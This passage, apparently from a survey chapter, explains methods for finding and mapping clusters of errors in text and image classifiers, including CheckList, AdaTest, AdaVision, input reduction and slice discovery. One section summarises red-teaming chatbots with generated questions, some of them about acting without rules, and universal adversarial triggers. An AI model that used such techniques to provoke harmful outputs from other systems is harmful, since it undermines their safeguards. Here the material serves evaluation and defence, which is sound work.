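| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list seems to have mattered most. Templates multiplied the number of cases by about forty but added less than one bug per person, although groups of six are too small for a precise comparison. The participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but someone who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

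CheckList can miss anything the tester does not think of, and its simple sentences may be easier to classify than real ones. The three commercial classifiers correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but BERT labelled them negative whenever the identity term was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian". These mistakes would give an auditor several seed errors at once.

### People and language models as testers

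An auditor can also ask people to break the classifier in any way they can, which developers call red teaming. In *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 project that Cabrera and colleagues describe, people quickly found websites that a classifier misclassified with high confidence. The project did not group the errors. Later tools give testers more help. One is for attacking a classifier that detects injuries in stories. In another, AdaTest, a language model suggests tests and a person chooses among them.

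A language model can also write all the test questions. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a DeepMind chatbot this way. They had a language model continue a list of questions to ask someone until it had written 500,000 different ones. The chatbot answered each question, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

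To see what the failures had in common, Perez and colleagues represented each question by the average of its words' embeddings. They sorted the questions into 100 groups using k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies near the centre of its group. One group contained questions about what the chatbot would do if there were no rules or consequences. Another contained questions about the chatbot's favourite things, and its answers to them were vulgar.

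This grouping used only the failures, so, as with user reports, a large group may simply reflect what the language model asked about most often. A second analysis avoids this problem by looking for phrases that often made an answer offensive. For example, the classifier flagged 46.3% of the answers that mentioned "invisibility", about 12.5 times the overall rate. Some of the phrases also helped identify a cause, such as an offensive joke that appeared 546 times in the chatbot's training data.

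Searching harder for failures can make the results less varied. When Perez and colleagues trained the question writer to provoke offensive answers, its success rate rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible". Those failures are a good starting point for studying one cluster, but an auditor who counted them would greatly overestimate how many different problems the chatbot had.

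People and language models seem to find different failures. Of the 100 phrases most likely to make an answer offensive, 37 were absent from an existing collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. The collection's small size, only 2,598 opening questions, may explain some of this difference. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the 500,000 that the language model wrote before any further training.

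A language model can also suggest groups that a human tester would overlook. Perez and colleagues used one to name 10,000 groups of people and write questions that would work with any of them. The chatbot they tested was often offensive about majority groups such as white men, which a tester working from a list of minorities would have left out. The generated names also included "Gnomes" and "people who like brunch", so someone has to check them.

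The method is harder to apply to a toxicity filter, because the auditor needs to know the correct label of every generated text. A second filter's labels are unreliable if it shares the first one's errors. The auditor could instead prompt the language model for harmless texts and count every flag as a false positive, but some of the texts will be harmful. People should therefore read at least the apparent errors before the auditor uses them as seeds.

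### Deleting words to see what the classifier relied on

Once an auditor has a text that the classifier gets wrong, input reduction can suggest which part of it matters. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, describe the procedure. It starts by measuring the importance of each word:

Importance of a word = score of the text − score of the text without that word

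The score here is the model's confidence in its original verdict. The procedure deletes the least important word, remeasures the importance of the remaining words, and repeats these steps while the verdict stays the same. In the following invented example, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 wrongly flags a sentence about a neighbour.

| Remaining text | Toxicity score | Next word to delete |
|---|---|---|
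| My gay neighbour bakes bread | 0.72 | bread |
| My gay neighbour bakes | 0.73 | bakes |
| My gay neighbour | 0.74 | My |
| gay neighbour | 0.75 | neighbour |
| gay | 0.78 | |

The auditor removes "bread" first because the full sentence scores 0.72 with it and 0.73 without it, giving the word an importance of −0.01. If the full sentence would score 0.06 without "gay", that word's importance is 0.66, so the auditor keeps it until the end. This calculation requires only the classifier's scores, although access to the classifier's internals makes it much faster.

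The remaining word is a likely cause, but not a certain one. Feng and colleagues applied input reduction to three models, one of which answered questions about a passage. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the procedure deleted "Broncos" first, which made the question impossible to answer. The model still gave the correct answer, with about 90% confidence, as further deletions reduced the question to "Where did practice Super?"

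On average, the procedure left about two words or fewer, and people could make little sense of them. When people judged whether one sentence follows from another, their accuracy on pairs where it does fell from 76% with the full sentences to 28% with the reduced ones. The leftover words are enough to produce the model's prediction, but the model may have used other words in the full text. Models are often overconfident about fragments because they never saw any in training. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019), which uses input reduction to look for the causes of a sentiment classifier's errors, also notes that the method needs meaningful confidence values on unfamiliar input.

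The auditor should therefore test the suspected word in new sentences. Even if the word usually accompanies harmful labels in the training data, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) explains that a cue in the data does not prove that a model uses it, and that researchers usually check this with new examples that break the cue. For "gay", these would be harmless sentences containing the word.

Some recent methods use importance to choose the tests. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) start with texts that a classifier gets right. They find the most important word in each, have a language model remove or soften it, and check whether the verdict changes. Two automatic checks then reject rewrites that seem to alter the meaning or read unnaturally.

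Deleting the most important word changed one classifier's prediction on 17.6% of film reviews, but only 1.7% of the attempts both changed the prediction and passed these checks. Without the checks, an auditor would collect hundreds of seeds that were not really errors.

The method found 2.3 times as many verified failures as simpler ways of changing texts, mostly because of the rewriting. When a language model rewrote the texts, choosing the word by importance produced verified failures in 4.63% of attempts, compared with 3.91% for a randomly chosen word. Importance helps more with understanding the failures afterwards. One classifier of software issues depended on the literal word "bug", even when the rest of the text clearly described an error. A news classifier changed its prediction for a story about European stocks when the rewrite removed "(AFP)", the name of a news agency.

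An auditor can also use unusual explanations to find inputs worth checking before anyone knows the correct labels. For classifiers that take an image and a text together, *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much each contributed to a prediction and flags inputs where the balance is unusual. In tests with planted shortcuts, the method flagged every case in which the model relied on a planted image feature and 73.8% of those in which it relied on planted text, with no false alarms. The test groups were small, with at most 15 inputs each.

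*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) generates altered images that change the classifier's prediction and has a teacher give feedback on them. Nobody needs to know the misleading feature in advance, but the teacher must be able to recognise it.

### One change that alters many verdicts

An auditor can turn a single failure into a general rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) automated this in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*. Their program takes a text that the classifier gets right and paraphrases it until the verdict changes. It then turns the difference into a rule, such as replacing "movie" with "film", and applies the rule to many other texts. It keeps rules that nearly always preserve the meaning, change many verdicts and do not duplicate one another. A person then makes the final selection.

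When a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews was tested, replacing "movie" with "film" made 2% of its correct predictions wrong, and replacing "is" with "was" made 4% wrong. In the published examples, changing "movie" to "film" turned negative predictions positive, and changing "film" to "movie" turned positive ones negative. These last two changes probably expose the same fault, a slight association of "film" with praise.

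Such a rule describes a possible cluster. The texts produced by the replacement form a slice, and the rule suggests why they fail, since nothing else has changed. The published percentages understate the error rate in that slice because they are shares of all correct verdicts, including those on texts to which the rule does not apply. For example, if a fifth of the correctly classified reviews contain "movie", a rule that replaces this word and turns 2% of all correct verdicts into errors does so for 10% of the correct verdicts on reviews containing it.

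*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, also requires patterns that a program can check, such as particular words or the relative length of two texts. An auditor can apply these patterns to new inputs without judging what the inputs mean.

The program found rules that caused more errors than the rules experts wrote. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training to write rules for the sentiment classifier and then review the generated ones. The participants' own rules turned 3.3% of the classifier's correct predictions into errors, while the generated rules they accepted did so for 10.9%. Reviewing also took less than half as long as writing. Retraining the classifier on rewritten examples lowered the error rate caused by a set of accepted rules from 12.6% to 3.4%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

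People and programs again found different errors. In 31% of comparisons on individual sentiment texts, only one of the two found a valid paraphrase that changed the classifier's verdict, and in 10% both did. The program was good at tiny changes, such as using a contraction, while people reorganised whole sentences.

Some phrases change a classifier's verdict when added to almost any text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) calls these phrases triggers. One model in the paper judged whether a second sentence followed from a first or contradicted it. Putting the word "nobody" before the second sentence made the model report a contradiction in 99.4% of the cases where the second sentence did follow.

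A word that works on so many inputs must exploit something general the model has learned. Wallace and colleagues found that their triggers matched known biases in the training data. Triggers are a less suitable source of seeds than rewriting rules, though. The texts they produce are often unnatural, and a word like "nobody" may change the meaning, so some of the new verdicts may not be wrong.

### OpenAI's moderation classifier

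OpenAI has described using several of these methods together to look for errors in the classifier behind its moderation service. The classifier scores texts for hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and harassment. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that it could wrongly label the phrase "all immigrants." as hate. They suggest this was likely because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were harmful.

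Those examples came from HateCheck, in which most sentences about each group are hateful. That is fine for a test, but as training data it links the groups' names to hate, much as Jigsaw's early data did.

To find more such phrases, Markov and colleagues ran input reduction on the training texts, deleting pieces of each text until the classifier's score fell below 0.8. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. They compared the remaining key tokens (words or parts of words) with the outputs of other companies' classifiers and with keyword lists, and concluded that about 97% really were signs of harmful content.

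They reviewed the other 3% by hand and found three problems. Irrelevant symbols such as full stops affected the score, some leftovers were so long that the classifier had probably memorised the text, and the classifier handled typos and deliberate misspellings badly. The 97% figure may be too high, because the other classifiers could have had the same faults. If they also reacted to "gay", for example, the comparison would have counted the word as a correct sign of hate.

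During red teaming, OpenAI's staff found errors that the review of key tokens had apparently missed. Texts containing "#" got high hate scores, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The classifier also gave high hate and violence scores to texts with words that can refer to race, so it could label "I hate black cats!" as hate. An earlier version had labelled "black women." as hateful with high confidence.

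To repair the classifier, Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with social groups to make hateful examples and with objects such as "black blanket" to make harmless ones. The classifier could no longer rely on the insult or the word "black" alone. They added 69,000 synthetic examples to about 90,000 public ones and measured average precision on real texts from OpenAI's users. Average precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly harmful, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the harmful texts. A perfect classifier scores 1.

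They tried this with both ordinary and adapted training. The adapted training also used 100,000 unlabelled user texts to make the classifier treat public and real texts more alike.

| Category | Ordinary training, before | Ordinary training, after | Adapted training, before | Adapted training, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.491 | 0.476 |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.643 | 0.577 |
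| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.529 | 0.531 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.453 | 0.507 |

The synthetic examples clearly improved the score for hate in ordinary training but slightly reduced it in adapted training. They also made the classifier from ordinary training worse at recognising extremely graphic violence. The small changes may be noise, since each score averages only three training runs and the harmful categories are rare. Real examples helped far more. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from users raised the score for hate in ordinary training from 0.551 to 0.843.

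We can't tell from these scores whether the original clusters disappeared. Average precision covers all kinds of hate, and Markov and colleagues give no error rates for harmless phrases about immigrants or Black women before and after the repair. They say that the repair reduced the bias only to some degree, and that the classifier might still give higher hate scores to texts containing "gay" and higher sexual scores to texts containing "her".

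## How does an auditor get from one error to the rest of its cluster?

An auditor changes the seed error a little at a time, tests each new version, and uses the versions that fail to decide what to try next. This adaptive search can find dozens of errors from one within minutes. But because the auditor chooses tests that are likely to fail, their failure rate will usually be higher than the error rate in the topic as a whole.

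### The procedure and an example

The steps are much the same whether a person or a program carries them out:

1. Guess what caused the seed error.
2. Write new inputs that change one thing at a time, so that each one keeps or removes the suspected cause.
3. Run the classifier on them, and check the correct label of every apparent error.
4. Keep the inputs that fail, and revise the guess to fit both the failures and the correct answers.
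5. Widen the search to inputs that differ more from the seed, until the failures stop.
6. Write down where they stop, with examples of the most similar inputs that the classifier gets right.

In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) report that Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier passed tests such as "I am a black woman" and "I am an Asian man" but labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative.

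The correct answers already rule out one explanation, since mentioning race is clearly not enough to cause the error. Several others remain, and an auditor could separate them with sentences like these:

| Possible cause | Sentence that tests it |
|---|---|
| The word "minority" | The party formed a minority government. |
| Any group that people associate with hardship | I am a refugee. |
| A general term for a group instead of its name | I belong to an ethnic group. |

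If the classifier labelled only the sentence about the government negative, the word itself would be the likely cause. The auditor should then look for more errors in political news as well as in statements about identity.

Ribeiro and Lundberg widened the search by topic instead. They moved from race to immigration, where "I am an undocumented person" was a borderline case. Further tests turned up stronger failures, such as "I am an undocumented new hire". After a few rounds, they found that the classifier also gave confident negative labels to "I am a cancer survivor", "I am hard of hearing" and "I opened a homeless shelter once".

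These errors may have a shared cause. The classifier might react to words that occur mostly in unhappy texts, such as "cancer", "homeless" and "hard". If so, it should also mislabel sentences such as "She studies cancer cells", which describe nobody's identity. But the errors for each word could also come from a different pattern in the training data, in which case the auditor has found several small clusters. Ribeiro and Lundberg sorted the errors by topic and did not test for a common cause.

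*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which six experienced researchers formed and tested such guesses about another sentiment model. One researcher found that the model labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" positive, and guessed that it would misjudge any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. Another made a similar guess after "They give their best effort, but they are always late", and wanted a language model to complete the template "The employee gives their best effort but ___" with slightly negative remarks. This template keeps the first half fixed, so only the second half varies. An auditor could also do the reverse, keeping "but I wasn't invited" and changing the happy event before it.

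An auditor needs several correct answers in a row to show that the failures have stopped. Suppose a classifier errs on 40% of the inputs in a cluster. If the tests are independent, it will get six in a row right with probability 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If it errs on only 20%, that probability is 26%, and the auditor needs 14 correct answers in a row to bring the probability below 5%.

The tests should also vary the wording. Microsoft's classifier correctly labelled "I really liked this place" positive but labelled "I really like this place" neutral. An auditor who tried only the past tense would have wrongly concluded that the classifier handled simple praise correctly.

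Sometimes the edge of a cluster is unclear because the correct label is unclear. When Rastogi and colleagues later had practitioners test Microsoft's sentiment classifier, some could not decide whether a negative label for "She is an illegal immigrant" was a mistake. The researchers had added a "Not sure" option for such cases. Without that option, an auditor may count unclear cases as errors and include too much in the cluster.

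### How AdaTest writes the next tests

Writing dozens of variants by hand is slow. Ribeiro and Lundberg therefore built AdaTest, which hands that work to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Each round has four steps:

1. AdaTest selects seven earlier tests from the current topic, favouring those that failed or came close. It lists them in a prompt with the strongest failures last, where they influence the language model most.
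2. The language model continues the list, typically producing 25 to 150 new tests.
3. AdaTest runs the classifier on all of them and sorts them by a failure score. In the example about identity, the score is the classifier's confidence that a sentence is negative.
4. The person reads the top few, rejects invalid tests and files the rest under a topic. The accepted tests can then appear in the next prompt.

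The person has to review the suggestions because a high score does not prove that the classifier is wrong. In the search that began with statements about identity, one high-scoring suggestion was "I am tired of being silenced", which really is negative. If the person had accepted it, the language model would probably have written more complaints in the next round, and the search would have drifted away from real errors.

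A continuous score also lets an auditor make progress before finding an error. One participant in a study of AdaTest started from "This is not good". The classifier's confidence in a positive label was 0 for that sentence, then rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good", 0.60 for a similar complaint about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

The classifier labels the pizza sentence correctly, but the sentence's score suggests that "I didn't think" is worth pursuing. An outside auditor who sees only the final labels would not have this hint.

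Microsoft says in a summary of the work for general readers that such errors are obvious once someone sees them but hard to find by hand, because they occur only with very specific phrasings. For instance, a commercial classifier handled "I have never been happier" correctly but labelled "I don't think that I've ever seen a nicer town" negative.

### How much faster is it?

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList, the method based on lists of abilities and sentence templates. Ten people with a background in machine learning tested the sentiment classifier and a model that suggests the next words of a text. For each task, they received a topic and four tests that the model passed, and had eight minutes to find failures. Not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates, they found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. A participant found fewer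 failures with AdaTest in only one case, by a single test.

Rastogi and colleagues report that people in earlier studies found 0.2 to 0.5 failures per minute with CheckList and 0.6 to 2 with AdaTest. They extended AdaTest so that people can also describe to the language model, in their own words, the tests they want. Six industry practitioners found 0.83 failures per minute with the extended version, although their tasks were broader than those in the original AdaTest study.

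None of these rates measures how often a classifier fails within a topic. The same sentiment classifier had shown an error rate of only 4% on an earlier CheckList test that included clearly positive sentences, and it had made no errors on a test of negated positive ones. Participants using AdaTest still found many failures on both topics. A search can therefore collect a long list of errors in an area where the classifier is usually right. To show that the list comes from an error cluster, the auditor must measure the error rate on inputs that the search did not select.

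AdaTest seems to help people without technical training even more. Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited 24 people in the United States, half progressive and half conservative, to test Jigsaw's Perspective toxicity filter. The participants looked for harmless political statements that the filter would label as toxic, using only statements they would feel comfortable posting. For each of two topics, left-wing and right-wing opinions, they spent five minutes with a simpler tool that showed the filter's output as they typed, then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

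Some of this gain may come from practice, because people always used AdaTest second. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could explain at most a 2.5-fold improvement, which would still leave a fourfold gain. They base this estimate on how much people improved with the simpler tool between their first and second topics.

The same study shows that the tester's background affects the quality of the tests. People writing for the other political side had to imagine what its supporters would consider appropriate to post. Six other participants checked whether they might post the statements themselves. They accepted statements from people who shared their politics about twice as often as statements from people who were role-playing. An auditor mapping errors on a group's language should therefore have members of that group check the tests.

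### The same tests on other vendors' classifiers

Once an auditor has mapped a cluster in one classifier, the same tests are a good starting point for auditing another classifier. Ribeiro and Lundberg ran the tests they had developed for Microsoft's sentiment classifier on Google's, and most of the topics revealed failures without any new tests.

Immigration was an exception, since Google's classifier passed every existing test on it. One round of new suggestions then produced two failures, "I am an immigrant myself" and "I am an immigrant, my parents are not." Ribeiro and Lundberg added the new tests and tried the larger set on Amazon's classifier, which again passed them all. One more round found errors on "I am a DREAMer" and "I am a DACAmented educator". Both terms refer to people who came to the United States as children without legal status, some of whom the DACA programme protects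 from deportation.

The three classifiers thus had a weakness on the same subject but failed on different sentences. An auditor who reused only the old tests would have missed the weakness in two of them. Ribeiro and Lundberg report examples, not error rates, so the weakness may be much smaller in one classifier than in another. It is also easier to find a few failures than a cluster when the search is aimed at each classifier in turn.

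### Do known errors help find more?

The comparisons with CheckList don't show how much following earlier failures helps on its own, because AdaTest also writes the tests for people. Gao and colleagues tested that effect more directly with AdaVision, a similar tool for image models. AdaVision retrieves images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion, instead of generating them.

AdaVision searches with CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space, so that a photograph of a stop sign lies close to the words "stop sign". An auditor types a topic, and AdaVision retrieves the nearest images and runs the model under test on them. The auditor then marks some of the results as correct, wrong or off-topic.

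In the next round, AdaVision mixes the topic's embedding with those of up to three images that the auditor has already marked. It selects these images at random but favours confident mistakes. An image that the model got wrong has a weight of 1 plus the model's confidence, and one that it got right has a weight of 1 minus the confidence. With four marked images, the chances for a single draw might be:

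| Verdict on the image | Model's confidence | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 | 47.5% |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 1.6 | 40% |
| Correct | 0.6 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.5% |

AdaVision averages the selected images' embeddings with random weights, then searches near a random point between this average and the topic's embedding. The search returns ordinary images of stop signs if the point is close to the topic, and images resembling the failures, such as signs partly covered by snow, if it is close to them. A small classifier trained on the auditor's marks moves likely failures to the top of the results.

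To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues chose 12 broad topics, such as "a photo of a banana" and "a photo of a cyclist on the road". For each topic, they retrieved 100 images with the adaptive search and 100 using the topic's name alone. With the same model and image collection, the adaptive search found significantly more failures on average. Its advantage appeared once it had found a few failures to follow. One would expect this if errors within a broad topic are concentrated in a few kinds of image.

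The experiment has two weaknesses. The comparison search used only words, so part of the gain could come from searching with any images, rather than specifically with images the model had misclassified. A third search that used only correctly classified images would settle this. One of the researchers also labelled all the images, which could have biased the labels in borderline cases.

Gao and colleagues then had 40 people with graduate training in the field look for weaknesses in models that classify images, detect objects or write captions. Each person used AdaVision in one round and a version without its adaptive features in the other. The rounds lasted 15 or 20 minutes, and a topic counted as a bug once a person had found 8 or 10 failures in it, depending on the task.

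| Result | AdaVision | Version without adaptive features |
|---|---|---|
| People who found at least one bug | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| People who found two or more | 12 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Average difficulty rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.05 | 4.10 |

People found nearly twice as many failures with the full version. This comparison is a less precise test of following failures than the experiment with 12 topics, because the simpler version also lacked automatic sorting and topic suggestions. The bugs are also defined by a number of failures, not a rate, so a patient person could reach ten failures in a topic that the model mostly handles well.

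In another comparison, Gao and colleagues measured error rates for topics from AdaVision and from Domino, an automatic method that groups similar errors in an existing labelled dataset and writes a caption for each group. They took 30 topics from AdaVision sessions and 30 from each of two versions of Domino, which differ in how they write captions. For every usable topic, they retrieved new images that matched the description and counted how many the model got wrong. They tested ViT-H/14, a large, accurate image classifier, and ResNet-50, an older and weaker one.

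| Source of the description | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the object only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

ViT-H/14 failed about 21 times as often on the AdaVision topics as on ordinary photographs of the same objects. People had found these topics by testing only ViT-H/14, but ResNet-50 also failed on most of the matching images. As with the sentiment classifiers, knowing where one model failed helped find errors in another.

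The gap between the two methods may be smaller in other settings. AdaVision's topics and the new images both came from LAION-5B, although Gao and colleagues excluded images that people had already seen. For each object, they also took the five AdaVision topics with the most failures. But they left out Domino captions that were nonsensical or missed the object, which were 62% of the template captions and 33% of the others. The comparison depends on the captions as well as the groups, so Domino could have found a real cluster and described it badly.

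Even the AdaVision topics covered more than the model's errors. ViT-H/14 correctly classified more than 70% of the images that matched them, so a more precise description might have better separated the failures from the correctly classified images.

### Asking a person about each candidate

Sometimes an auditor has thousands of labelled inputs and wants to know which ones share the pattern of a known error. In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed active slice discovery, in which a program chooses inputs for a person to check.

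One example begins with GPT-5's wrong answer about London and Montreal. The search program might next propose a question about moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris. A person confirms that GPT-5 gets this wrong too and that the mistake is similar. The program then updates its slice model, a small classifier that estimates whether an input belongs with the confirmed examples. After the update, it selects another candidate.

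Selecting the candidates that the slice model was least certain about worked best. If the model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.97, 0.52 and 0.08 of belonging to the slice, the person should check the one at 0.52. The model is already fairly certain about the other two, so checking them would probably improve the model less. Checking uncertain cases helps locate the edge of the slice. AdaTest instead shows the person the most likely failures first, which produces more examples from inside the slice.

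Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on comments from Jigsaw's toxicity dataset, representing each comment by the internal activity of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. They used the dataset's existing group labels in place of the person's answers. For a slice labelled "disagree", the best slice model reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 (2%) of the 12,504 available answers. A simpler model needed 3,500 answers to reach 81.0%. That model reached 83.0% with 1,000 answers when it used a representation designed to separate the language model's internal features.

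Slices about identity, such as "female" and "christian", were easier, needing only a few hundred answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that comments in these slices share more vocabulary. Slices based on reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", improved little with fewer than 1,000 answers in the main comparison. This is a warning for auditors, because they could also find a cluster with an obvious shared word by searching for that word.

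The experiment measured how well the method recovers slices that people had already defined. It did not start from an unexplained error and look for a new cluster. Zhang and colleagues also give no error rates for the slices, so some may not be error clusters.

Accuracy can also be misleading when few inputs belong to a slice. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 comments belong to one, and compare two slice models:

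| Slice model | Members found | Other comments wrongly included | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every comment | 0 of 200 | 0 | 98% |
| Accepts likely members | 160 of 200 | 300 | 96.6% |

The model with the higher accuracy is useless. The other finds 80% of the cluster's members (its recall), and 35% of the comments it accepts belong to the cluster (its precision), compared with 2% of randomly chosen comments. An auditor needs both recall and precision, but Zhang and colleagues don't report them.

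The 85.8% result is therefore hard to judge. If a fifth of the comments belonged to the "disagree" slice, a model that assigned no comments to it would score 80%. The published figure is also the best of several configurations on the test data, which tends to make it somewhat too high.

### Balancing broad and narrow search

An auditor with a limited number of tests must decide whether to explore around a known error or look for a new one. ProbeLLM (Huang et al., 2026) automates this decision for language models. It uses questions with definite answers, so each response is either right or wrong, like a classifier's prediction.

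ProbeLLM starts from questions in existing test sets that the model being tested got wrong, then alternates between two kinds of search. In the narrow search, which Huang and colleagues call Micro, a second language model makes small changes to an earlier question, such as replacing a name. In the broad search, called Macro, the second model receives representative questions from the areas already covered and writes one on a different topic. It can run Python code or search the web to work out the correct answer.

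To choose between the two, ProbeLLM gives each a score that adds a bonus for having few tests so far:

Score = failures / tests + β × √(ln(total tests) / tests)

The constant β sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that β = 1, and that the narrow search has found 40 failures in 80 tests and the broad search 6 in 20.

| Search | Tests | Failure rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 80 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
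| Broad | 20 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

ProbeLLM runs the broad search next despite its lower failure rate, because that rate is based on only 20 tests and is less certain than the narrow search's, which is based on 80. If the broad search's next two questions produce no failures, its score falls to 0.73 and ProbeLLM returns to the narrow search. After choosing a search, ProbeLLM uses the same rule to choose which earlier question to build on.

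ProbeLLM automates the step of writing down where the failures stop. After the search, it groups similar failures and has a language model describe each group. The language model sees a few typical failures, along with failures from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. In the example about cities, a wrong answer about London and Montreal could be paired with a correct one about Oslo and Rome. With the correct answer for comparison, the language model might write "fails when the colder city is further south" instead of the broader "fails to compare latitudes".

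Huang and colleagues tested 12 language models, with 100 searches from each of five test sets. Between 31% and 90% of the new questions caused failures, depending on the model and the test set. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the rate was 71% to 90%. The rates for two earlier automatic methods were 38% to 67% and 35% to 46%, although one of those methods was designed to make models break their rules rather than to map their errors.

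The search also found more varied failures than the existing test sets did. Llama's failures on existing tests formed 4 groups averaging 60 questions, while those from ProbeLLM formed 19 groups averaging 13. Both sets contained about 240 grouped failures, so the higher number of groups does not come from having more errors, though some of it may come from splitting broad topics more finely.

For the five models with published figures, 32% to 51% of failures did not fit any group. These failures looked isolated, at least with the grouping method that Huang and colleagues used, even though the search was designed to follow failures.

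Five annotators checked samples of the results. They judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct, and when shown four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time. Wrong or doubtful reference answers could still matter for strong models. If 6.4% of questions have one and a model appears to fail on 31%, up to about a fifth of its apparent failures could actually be correct answers.

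These results do not show how much the narrow search contributed. Huang and colleagues found no consistent relation between the balance of broad and narrow tests and the failure rate. They also argue mathematically that a narrow search will succeed. If every similar question fails with probability at least p, then n independent tests find another failure with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2 and n = 10, that is at least 89%. But the argument works only if failures have failing neighbours, which is what an auditor wants to find out. AdaVision's comparison on 12 topics is better evidence that they do.

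### More errors of the same kind

A search that follows failures tends to find more failures of the same kind. This is useful for mapping one cluster but can miss others. For example, most of the questions written to provoke DeepMind's chatbot came to contain the word "invisible".

*Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) measured this tendency in people. Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT could recognise a writer's stance on feminism or climate change. They used a close copy of AdaTest in one session, and in the other they also had Weaver, a tool that shows a map of related concepts generated by a language model.

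With the copy of AdaTest, the students increasingly returned to kinds of concepts they had already covered. With Weaver, they identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing, and these covered 47.7% more groups of similar concepts. Yet they found about 11 failing tests in each session. Yang and colleagues expect the wider search to find more failures over a longer period, but they did not test this.

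The groups in this study are ideas for tests, not error clusters, so the result does not show that Weaver reveals more clusters. The students also spent the last five minutes of each session only choosing concepts, which is easier with a ready-made list. Weaver introduced its own bias, since students who used it rarely considered women in science and technology, a subject that students without it explored.

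To limit the problem, AdaTest adds random noise to the scores, skips each test with 25% probability when it builds a prompt, and penalises tests that resemble ones already selected. In one small trial, a bilingual person without technical training looked for gender errors in translations. Working alone, this person combined 15 subjects with 11 descriptions, all about relatives and jobs, and found 4 errors. With AdaTest, the same person found 32 errors, involving 30 subjects and 27 descriptions.

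AdaVision users, who also received suggestions for new topics, were much more likely to find two separate bugs than people without its adaptive features. Following failures therefore need not narrow a search, as long as something also leads the auditor to new topics.

Another auditor can also do this. In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, six practitioners created 27 topics of their own across two tasks, and only two topics overlapped.

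## How are clusters found in a labelled test set?

A slice discovery method can automate much of the search when an auditor has a labelled test set. It takes a classifier and the labelled data and returns slices of the data with high error rates. It needs no seed error and, unlike active slice discovery, doesn't require a person to judge candidates one by one. The best methods fairly often recover faults that researchers planted in image classifiers, but few studies have tried them on text.

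### The task and the measure of success

Eyuboglu and colleagues define the task formally. The inputs are a trained classifier and n labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). The output is a set of slicing functions ψ₁, …, ψₖ, each of which gives 1 for the examples in its slice and 0 for all others. If the classifier really does badly on certain slices S, the method succeeds when each of them has a matching function:

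For every S there is a ψ such that P(x belongs to S | ψ(x, y) = 1) > β

The threshold β is the lowest acceptable precision. The definition doesn't include recall. If the true slice is the 200 comments about deafness from the earlier example, a function that picks out ten of them and nothing else has a precision of 100%, although it misses the other 190. The definition also doesn't penalize useless extra slices, even though someone has to read them.

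Nobody knows the true slices of an ordinary classifier, so Eyuboglu and colleagues planted faults in the 1,235 models described earlier. They usually score a method by precision-at-10, which takes the ten examples the method places most firmly in a slice and measures the share that belong to the planted slice. A trained classifier can have other weak slices, and a method gets no credit for finding them. To avoid this problem, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated classifiers whose errors outside the planted slice were random.

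### Combinations of recorded attributes

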